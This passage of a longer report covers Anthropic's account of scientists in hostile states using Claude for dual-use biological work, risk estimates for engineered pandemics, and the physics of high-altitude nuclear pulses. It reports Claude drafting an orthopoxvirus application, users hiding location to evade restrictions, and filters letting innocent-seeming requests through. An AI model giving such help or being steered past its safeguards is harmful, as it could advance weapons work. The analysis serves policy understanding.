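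| Animal venoms | A state-supported search for painkillers and other medicines | Whether anyone wanted the paralysing compounds that the work also covered | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Why the researcher wanted the descriptions kept vague | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports |

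Anthropic is the only source for all of this. It withheld the names of the countries, institutions and scientists, partly because the scientists may have done nothing wrong and exposure could harm them. The public cannot verify such claims, and an X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that nobody can. But Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies concerned, and they may be able to check some of them.

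The bird flu case is the most alarming if the suspicion is right. People have almost no immunity to these viruses, which have killed about half of those with confirmed infections. The viruses do not yet spread efficiently from person to person, but the researcher planned to study changes linked to airborne spread, and the group probably had samples of the virus. The plan was at a very early stage. Anthropic's filters had kept the work on its weakest models, and the company estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

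Claude helped most where the danger was least clear. It refused the chikungunya application, which openly proposed a more harmful virus, but wrote the entire orthopoxvirus application, whose stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Filters act on the content of a request, so the research that gets through will look more innocent, and some of it will be innocent. This selection also makes it hard to judge Anthropic's claim that its filters are robust in the areas they cover, because the company can report only the misuse it noticed.

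The users had all hidden who or where they were, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign. It is a weak sign, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, and a scientist there with a harmless project would have to do the same to use it. Anthropic says it closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where Claude can be used. The military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports are better grounds for suspicion, though researchers also keep details vague to protect a patent or an unpublished result.

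Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that the five cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude has contributed. In its view, they show that states of concern sponsor research with both peaceful and military uses, and that their scientists want American AI models badly enough to break the rules. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, overstates these findings, since Anthropic explicitly does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

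People directed the work in every case. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

### Telling defensive research from weapons work

Scientists need to know what makes a virus dangerous to develop a vaccine or recognise a dangerous strain early, but someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous needs the same knowledge. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that a Google DeepMind researcher made this point to the Financial Times.

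The same difficulty arises in international law. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be lawful in one laboratory and part of a banned programme in another, depending on its purpose. A chatbot asked to help with such an experiment cannot verify that purpose.

Sometimes users don't know that their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which thousands of researchers worked on what most of them believed was basic or defensive science. A scientist in a programme like that could ask questions in good faith, and analysing the conversation would not reveal a bad intention.

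Digi24 reports that scientists at Los Alamos trained an AI system in 2025 to predict how the powerful nerve toxins of sea snails act on human cells, which could help in developing antidotes. Chinese researchers then used the published results to develop a tool for designing new toxins. They said the tool was only for medicines, but American officials were worried. The two projects used much the same knowledge, and each government is likely to trust its own scientists' account of how they meant to use it.

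Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot work for advanced biology, because a filter strict enough to stop every dangerous project would also block a great deal of medical work. It therefore wants to reserve the most powerful biological abilities for users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough data to notice misuse.

Checks of this kind would help more against outsiders, such as a cult with no laboratory affiliation, than against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of his credentials. A state could give its weapons scientists genuine university posts so that they would pass too. The checks would also make it harder for scientists at small or little-known institutions to get access, whatever their purpose.

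### The ricin investigation in India and MI5's warning

The users in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. In 2025 Indian police investigated an alleged terrorist plot in which they suspected a doctor and several others of trying to produce ricin, a deadly toxin. Digi24 reported that the suspects had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about making it.

The investigation is public, but the plot and its purpose remain allegations. It is unclear whether AI helped. Chat records could show that a suspect asked a chatbot a question, but uplift depends on what the suspect would have managed without it, and people were interested in ricin as a weapon long before chatbots existed. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack could not have started an epidemic.

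Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about AI-enabled bioweapons in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that they were "not yet realised" but were the misuse of AI to which he would "attach greatest weight". He described two risks that closely match Anthropic's thresholds. AI could give dangerous knowledge to people with little skill if safeguards failed, or it could generate new pathogens.

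McCallum has access to secret intelligence and doesn't sell AI models, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he gave no public evidence of a biological plot involving AI, and his words imply that MI5 had not found a completed one. MI5 has found terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. It has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum said should "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

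Many security specialists share his concern. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 of them, and 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. Respondents worried most that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled groups and states. These results reflect specialists' beliefs, as did the virologists' forecasts for the novice trial.

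Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, is more sceptical. He told The Guardian that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium. He thinks the same is true of biological weapons, and that AI would make little difference to someone who already has the materials and facilities. His point about getting materials fits the Indian suspects better than it fits a state laboratory. His claim that AI would add little is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's cases, in which scientists who apparently had laboratories still went to considerable trouble to use Claude. They may only have wanted to save time on paperwork, but the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with models that Anthropic considers its weakest.

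## Estimates of the chance and death toll of an engineered pandemic

Nobody has confirmed an engineered pandemic, so researchers can't calculate a probability from past cases. They have to extrapolate from much smaller attacks, build a model, or ask people for their judgement. Their estimates look very inconsistent, partly because they cover different outcomes and time periods. For example, a 0.3% chance that an epidemic kills 100,000 people in a given year and a 0.01% chance of human extinction by 2100 could both be right.

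### Extrapolating from small attacks

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) started with the historical record. Terrorists carried out, threatened or faked about one biological attack a year between 1972 and 2014, and almost none of these killed anyone. States used biological weapons, or may have used them, 18 times between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance per year. Many of those cases came from wars between great powers, which are rare, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved the rate to 10%. They assumed a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people. The worst of the Japanese attacks on Chinese towns started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000.

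Nothing in this record comes close to a global catastrophe, which they loosely define as 100 million deaths, let alone extinction. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their simplest estimate from an existing survey. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried about these risks than most, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the answers are likely to be highly subjective and unreliable.

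Another method started from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a risk analysis, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The resulting chance of either outcome is between one in 60 million and about one in a million per year.

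They call the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", but the final answer is directly proportional to it. The earlier steps also involve judgement. Gryphon's 1,021-page analysis took account of the volume of air a typical duck inhales each minute, according to the science magazine Undark, but analysts still have to choose which accident records are relevant and whose estimate of a virus's lethality to believe.

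The last method assumes that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, in which making an attack ten times deadlier always divides its frequency by the same number. For chemical and biological terrorism, earlier studies put that number at about three, which gives

chance that an attack kills more than N people = 1 / √N

The chance that an attack would kill five billion people is about one in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that killing five billion people would lead to extinction, so they estimated the yearly risk of extinction at about one in 700,000. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave a yearly risk of one in two million.

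This estimate extrapolates a very long way from very small attacks. It also seems to start from too high a rate. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the data killed anyone. With one deadly attack every 42 years instead of one a year, the estimate would fall to about one in 30 million. But past attacks are weak evidence about future technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of danger, so they call their historical models conservative.

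If the power law is even roughly right, most expected deaths come from the rarest attacks. An attack ten times as deadly happens about a third as often, so it adds about three times as many expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing the worst attacks is a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small ones. Whether it is also a better use of money than ordinary health care depends on how much weight is given to future generations. When they heavily discounted future lives, health care was the better use of money in both of the models based on historical data.

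### Ord's estimate and the 2022 forecasting tournament

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a much higher figure in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, compared with one in 10,000 for a natural pandemic. Existential catastrophe here includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The estimate is a considered judgement, not the output of a model, and Ord says it could easily be three times too high or too low.

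The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put similar questions to 169 people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A little over half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. Participants made forecasts, debated them within their own group and then with the other group, and could revise them at each stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimates of biological catastrophe.

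That praise is based largely on the debates, but the debates excluded the questions about engineered pathogens. The organisers worried that discussing these questions could spread dangerous ideas, so they asked them in separate surveys before and after the tournament.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of such a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.01% and 1%.

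The table converts each estimate to a yearly average.

| Estimate | Outcome | Published figure | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | Extinction | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | Extinction or permanent collapse | Yearly | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction | Yearly | 1 in 700,000 |
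| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 30 over 100 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Tournament experts | 10% of humanity dies | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 10% of humanity dies | 0.8% by 2100 | 1 in 10,000 |

An average doesn't show change over time, and someone who expects biotechnology to become more dangerous would put most of the risk in later decades. The superforecasters' extinction estimate is close to the terrorism model's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because nobody could check either estimate.

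### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

These totals do not show who the attacker would be. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. In the model, each actor has to complete a chain of steps. The chance of success at each step depends on the actor's "power", meaning resources and ability, and follows an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

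In an invented example, 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at every step, and ten strong actors each have an 80% chance. Each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 5.1 |

With six steps, a success would almost certainly come from one of the ten strong actors, but with four it would more likely come from one of the 100,000 weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern in its abstract: the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. AI could have this effect by taking over whole steps or by improving the odds at each one. If it raised the weak actors' chance at each step from 10% to 20%, their expected successes over six steps would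 rise 64-fold, from 0.1 to 6.4.

The result reverses if one step is very hard. Suppose weak actors have a one in 100,000 chance of completing one step in the four-step chain, and strong actors have a 20% chance. The expected number of successes would then be 0.001 for the weak group and about one for the strong group. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success.

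Montague (2023), a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that such a step exists. He thinks that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. Spread depends mostly on the hosts, including their immunity and behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's genes. He thinks even a superintelligent AI could not, because the necessary data do not exist. He concludes that only a large, deliberate programme could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe, and that governments should therefore put more effort into detecting such programmes and less into restricting access to biotechnology.

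Montague says Sandberg and Nelson believe weak actors pose most of the danger, but their abstract makes a weaker claim. His estimate of the difficulty is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Its main limitation is that it applies to new organisms, whereas a natural pathogen may already spread well. He replies that health authorities would recognise a known disease such as smallpox and already have vaccines for it. This is less reassuring for influenza, which is also a known disease, because Gryphon estimated the toll of a laboratory escape at 4 million to 80 million deaths.

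Much of the research nevertheless concerns lone attackers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Another summary of the paper from the centre gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, so the result is sensitive to the inputs.

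In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the model of actors. They warn that this focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. The model supports their warning as long as the chain of steps remains long or contains one very hard step.

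### The 2025 forecast of AI's effect

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most detailed survey on how AI might change the risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

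The survey gives a risk for one year. If the risk stayed the same each year and the years were independent, then

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)¹⁰

If the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.985 to the tenth power, or about 86%. The ten-year risk is therefore about 14%.

| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 3.0% |
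| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

These figures are much higher than the tournament's mainly because the threshold is about 8,000 times lower. An epidemic just over the threshold would be terrible but nowhere near a global catastrophe. The ten-year figures are only illustrative, since both AI and the defences against disease will change after 2028.

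In a later survey by the institute, Parry and colleagues explain that "human-caused" includes accidents, such as a laboratory leak, as well as attacks. Some of the 0.3% may therefore be unrelated to terrorists or weapons programmes.

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. The panel assumed that developers did not make the most advanced models available for download and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). It also assumed that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Those conditions are not fully met in late 2026, so the 0.4% estimate applies to a safer world than today's.

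Within months, AI had progressed faster than the panel forecast. Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. AI could probably also perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats, another ability in the survey.

The fivefold rise to 1.5% that the earlier panel forecast did not appear in a later survey. Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had passed the virology test, and their 77 forecasters gave a median yearly risk of 0.3% for 2028. After learning that chatbots had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory, the 65 who answered again lowered it to 0.2%. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, since the later one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Someone who imagines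 AI passing a virology test five years early may also imagine faster progress in everything else, including practical help in the laboratory, so the 1.5% is better evidence of how much the test result would have alarmed experts in advance than of how much danger it added.

The later panel also considered possible results from a repeat of the novice trial. If 25% of people with chatbots completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median forecast for 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold gain for novices would therefore slightly more than double the risk. This could be because novices account for only about a third of the original risk, and the rest comes from skilled attackers and accidents that the gain would not affect.

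Forecasters also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Over ten years, those risks are 0.05% and 9.6%. The range narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, though this could be partly because people followed the group.

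### Could a pathogen kill everyone?

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examine the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In passages quoted by The Sociable, they conclude that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone intentionally sought it, and that even then the attacker would face significant constraints. To cause extinction, a pathogen acting alone would have to remain more than 99% lethal as it spread.

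To cause human extinction, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. If it infected all eight billion people and killed 99% of them, 80 million would survive. If it killed 99.99%, 800,000 would survive. If it killed 99% of the people it infected but missed one person in twenty, more than 470 million would survive.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several reasons why it would be hard for a pandemic to kill close to 100% of people. Some people live in remote places, a few may be genetically resistant, and governments would respond with treatments and isolation. Evolution may also select against the most lethal diseases, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. Montague notes that rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill, but Covid-19, with a fatality rate well below 1%, has killed far more people because it spreads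 so easily.

The argument that extinction is possible starts from the extreme traits already found in different diseases. Untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that no known disease combines all the worst traits, but think biotechnology might eventually produce one that does. However, these traits may occur separately because they are difficult to combine, and the examples don't show whether someone could overcome that difficulty.

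Historical evidence partly supports this. European diseases helped destroy up to 98% of some Native American peoples, often because several diseases arrived at once in a population without immunity. No modern pandemic has killed nearly as large a share of a population, but Abenaki communities, whose ancestors suffered the 98% loss, still exist. Disease has also wiped out some amphibian species and a species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island. Unlike the rat, humans live on every continent and can deliberately avoid infection.

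A disease could lead to human extinction without killing everyone itself. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon accept that an attacker might combine several methods, in which case the pathogen might not need to stay above 99% lethality. Survivors might also fail to rebuild. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow for this by assuming that one in ten attacks that kill five billion people would end in extinction. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and it is hard to improve because nothing comparable has ever happened.

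Few potential attackers would also intend to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had tried to build a weapon capable of it. They cite Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted extinction, but its leader, Asahara, taught that his followers would survive. A few radical environmentalists have called for an end to the human species, though none has come close to having the means. RAND's conditions therefore exclude nearly every known attacker. An AI system with aims of its own might not share human reasons for restraint, which is why RAND asked about AI in particular.

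Finally, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty should make people more worried. Suppose a careful analysis puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The combined risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, but it does not justify any particular larger one, because the one in a thousand is itself a guess.

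Pandemics are still a serious concern. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes them, along with nuclear war, as more tangible dangers than AI doom. On the evidence so far, RAND's conclusion is more convincing for a single pathogen than for a long collapse with several causes.

### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Experts and forecasters disagree most about the most extreme outcome. In the 2025 survey, experts and generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people in 2028. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate was about four times the superforecasters' for the death of 10% of humanity by 2100, and 100 times theirs for extinction.

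Most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters about extinction is over what happens after a catastrophe has begun. The experts' median estimate for extinction is a third of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' is one eightieth. The experts thought a catastrophe about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and seem to have thought it about 27 times as likely to end in extinction. This comparison is rough, because each median comes from a separate question and may be a different person's answer.

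Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and disease has never come close to killing all of humanity. Experts spend more time on how a new technology could break that pattern. They may know about dangers they cannot discuss openly, which would have made it harder to persuade anyone in the tournament. But people who already fear engineered pandemics are more likely to make a career of preventing them, so a panel of biorisk experts may be more worried than other equally knowledgeable scientists.

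Track records give only limited reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. Their forecasts came closest to the result of the novice trial, but both groups expected AI to take until about 2030 to reach abilities that it reached in 2025. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which is little evidence of skill at judging a one in 10,000 chance over most of a century.

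Some of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Compared with superforecasters, they predicted more bioweapons attacks that kill at least 1,000 people but fewer that kill at least 100,000, even though they gave a higher chance of an engineered pathogen killing 10% of humanity. These answers could be consistent if the experts expected accidents to cause many of the largest disasters, or thought that the few attacks that kill at least 100,000 would often kill far more. The answers could also mean that people are bad at assigning very small probabilities.

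The dispute over extinction makes little difference to many policy decisions. Even the superforecasters' 0.8% chance of losing a tenth of humanity implies at least 6.4 million expected deaths by 2100, and the experts' 3% implies at least 24 million. Either figure could justify spending heavily on screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks, if these measures removed a reasonable share of the risk. The hundredfold gap between the extinction estimates matters far more to people who, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, also count the loss of future generations.

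## The 1962 high-altitude nuclear tests and how the pulse works

Unlike engineered pandemics, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses have already happened. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded nuclear weapons far above the Earth, and some equipment on the ground stopped working. The following year a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so these few explosions remain the main direct evidence of what such a pulse does.

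### Starfish Prime and the Honolulu streetlights

Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the US military exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll. The test, Starfish Prime, lit up the sky over Honolulu, about 1,450 km away, and some of the city's streetlights went out at the same moment. Toby Clairmont, an official at Hawaii's emergency management agency, says in *Electromagnetic Pulse Attack Would Devastate Hawaii* (2017) that nobody had expected an effect at that distance.

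Vittitoe investigated the failures for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989). About 30 strings of lights failed, or roughly 1% of the city's streetlights. A newspaper reported about 300 failed lights, although 30 strings of the usual 20 lamps would be closer to 600. The bulbs survived, but the pulse damaged coin-sized fuses, each made of two lead disks with a small air gap between them. When the voltage across the gap got too high, a spark melted some of the lead, and the current bypassed the lamps. Workers filed the disks clean and put them back, which took about five minutes per string.

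One rival explanation was that the flash in the sky had triggered the photocells that switched the lights on and off. Vittitoe rejected this because the photocells had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes. Coincidence is also unlikely, since even a severe storm typically knocked out only about four strings.

He then calculated that the pulse would have produced a peak of about 950 volts at the fuse in one of the circuits that failed. Fuses of that type burned through at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 volts, so a pulse this close to the threshold would break some fuses but not others, which is what happened. The pulse also needed to do little more than start the spark, because the circuit's own current supplied most of the energy that melted the lead.

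Vittitoe does not claim his analysis is rigorous, because the city had thrown away its records and he had to guess at details of the wiring. But his conclusion that the pulse caused the failures is convincing, and so is the evidence that the damage was slight. Other reports from Hawaii mention burglar alarms going off and damage to a microwave telephone link, but the power company's distribution equipment was unharmed. Clairmont's remark that such an explosion "shuts down power and phones" therefore describes much more damage than Starfish caused.

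The satellites failed because of radiation, not the pulse. Starfish filled part of near-Earth space with fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt. Satellites that passed through the belt accumulated damage, and three of them, Ariel, TRAAC and Transit 4B, soon failed. Their loss is evidence of a danger to satellites, but not of how a pulse affects equipment on the ground.

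### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

In October and November 1962 the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton weapons high above Kazakhstan. They were much smaller than the Starfish bomb, but they exploded over inhabited land crossed by long telephone and power lines.

The best-documented failure is that of an overhead communications line about 500 km long. Engineers had divided the line into sections of 40 to 80 km, each with fuses and gas-filled surge protectors. According to *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998), the line failed because the pulse damaged these devices, reportedly knocking out the protection in every section.

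*The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also mentions damage to power-line insulators, diesel generators and radar systems. Popular accounts add a fire that burned down a power station in the city of Karaganda and the shutdown of 1,000 km of buried power cable, often without giving a source.

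The reports of the line failure deserve the most trust. Greetsai and colleagues, who worked at a physics institute in Moscow, published their account in an engineering journal and checked the failure against calculations. IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)*, a technical report from the body that sets international electrical standards, also treats the Soviet tests as having had real effects on civilian equipment. The power station fire is much less certain. Even if it happened, something other than the pulse could have caused it, and there is no public investigation to consult.

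These reports all reached Western scientists decades late, some of them informally after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they are incomplete. Futurescience's *Soviet Test 184*, a page on a private website, notes that nobody has publicised the pulse effects of the Soviet high-altitude tests of 1961. No public record lists the equipment in Kazakhstan that kept working, and people are more likely to remember spectacular failures than generators that ran normally. About 1% of the streetlights in Honolulu failed, but nobody can calculate a similar percentage for Kazakhstan.

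### How gamma rays become a pulse

Physicists expected nuclear explosions to produce electromagnetic signals, because even conventional explosives can. According to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of an American government handbook on nuclear weapons, it took them several years to realise how serious the effects could be. The signals from the high-altitude tests were far stronger than early theories had predicted. Physicists later worked out how the fastest part, E1, arises:

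1. The explosion gives off a very short burst of gamma rays, which are similar to X-rays but have more energy. They carry only about 0.1% of the bomb's total energy.
2. The gamma rays travel freely through space until they reach the upper atmosphere. There they hit air molecules and knock electrons loose.
3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and they all turn together. Electrons moving together form an electric current.
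4. The sudden current gives off radio waves, just as a current in a transmitter's aerial does. Gamma rays and radio waves both travel at the speed of light, so the waves from all the electrons add up to a single sharp pulse, which continues down to the ground.

E1 usually reaches its peak within a few billionths of a second and is over in about a millionth of a second. The air absorbs the gamma rays before they reach the ground. This is also why a bomb that explodes at ground level produces a strong pulse only nearby, where the blast does far more damage.

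Although E1 can reach everywhere within sight of the explosion, its strength varies greatly. In one sample calculation by Savage and colleagues, the average peak across the exposed area was about a tenth of the highest. One spot near the centre gets almost no E1, because the electrons there travel along the magnetic field and so do not turn. A map that circles the exposed area therefore exaggerates the danger if it implies that everything inside gets the full pulse.

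E1 is powerful but carries little energy. At a field of 50,000 volts per metre, a common benchmark for the peak, about 6.6 million watts pass through each square metre. If the field stayed that strong for 50 billionths of a second, it would deliver only about a third of a joule to each square metre, roughly the energy of an apple falling 30 cm. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* finds no evidence that the pulse physically harms people. But a microscopic part in a computer chip can fail if a very small amount of energy reaches it.

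### Why E2 resembles lightning and E3 a solar storm

E2 comes from gamma rays that arrive late. Some have bounced off air molecules, and others are produced when neutrons from the bomb hit the air. They create a much weaker field that lasts up to about a second. Its strength and timing are similar to a nearby lightning strike's pulse, so ordinary lightning protection can handle most of it. The main concern is that E1 arrives first and may already have damaged that protection.

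E3 occurs when hot, electrically charged debris from the explosion pushes against the Earth's magnetic field and distorts it for seconds to minutes. A geomagnetic storm, in which charged particles from the sun disturb the field, has much the same effect. In both cases, the changing magnetic field produces a weak electric field along the ground, which drives slowly changing currents through long power lines.

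The weak field matters because power lines are long. Suppose the field is 2 volts per kilometre. Along a 300 km line it adds up to 600 volts, which drives a current of 100 amperes if the whole circuit has a resistance of 6 ohms. A one-metre cable in the same field gets only 0.002 volts, so E3 does not directly threaten a laptop or a phone.

Transformers raise and lower the voltage on the grid. They are designed for alternating current, which reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second. A slowly changing current flows in one direction for much longer and magnetises the transformer's iron core more than its designers intended. The transformer can then overheat, distort the power supply, and put extra strain on the rest of the grid.

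| Part | How long it lasts | Closest natural equivalent | Equipment most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | About a millionth of a second | None this fast over such a wide area | Electronics, especially those connected to long cables, including grid controls |
| E2 | Up to about a second | Lightning | Equipment whose surge protection is missing or already damaged |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Geomagnetic storm | Long power lines and the large transformers connected to them |

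E1 can stop a machine from working without breaking it. Savage and colleagues distinguish permanent damage from temporary upset, such as a controller that freezes until someone restarts it. At a site with no staff, an upset could go unnoticed. If the frozen device protects a substation from faults, its owner might discover the problem only when a fault occurs and the protection fails.

### What the Quebec blackout says about slow currents

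The best evidence that slow currents can bring down a modern grid comes from solar storms. On 13 March 1989, a geomagnetic storm drove currents through the long power lines of Quebec, in Canada. Equipment that stabilised the voltage shut off automatically, and the whole provincial grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting power to some six million people. The storm also damaged a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

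Most customers in Quebec had electricity again after about nine hours. Recovery was quick because most equipment had disconnected without serious damage, so engineers could restart the grid instead of rebuilding it. The Quebec outage is therefore good evidence that slow currents can cause a sudden, very large blackout, but it does not support predictions of one that lasts for months.

The 1989 storm is an imperfect guide to E3. A bomb can produce a stronger field, but a solar storm can last for hours or days, which gives transformers much more time to overheat. Quebec was also unusually exposed, because its power lines are very long and the rock beneath it conducts electricity poorly, so more of the current flows through the grid. A solar storm also has no E1, which in a nuclear pulse might disable some of the control and communication equipment that engineers would use to restart the grid.

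### Turning a field into a voltage

Volts per metre measure how much voltage a field can produce along a conductor such as a wire. For a short conductor lined up with the field, the sum is simple:

voltage = field strength × length of conductor

A field of 50,000 volts per metre induces 500 volts across a conductor 1 cm long, an example from Vermeer's study of electromagnetic pulses as a defence against a rogue AI. Modern chips normally run on a few volts, so 500 could destroy an unprotected part.

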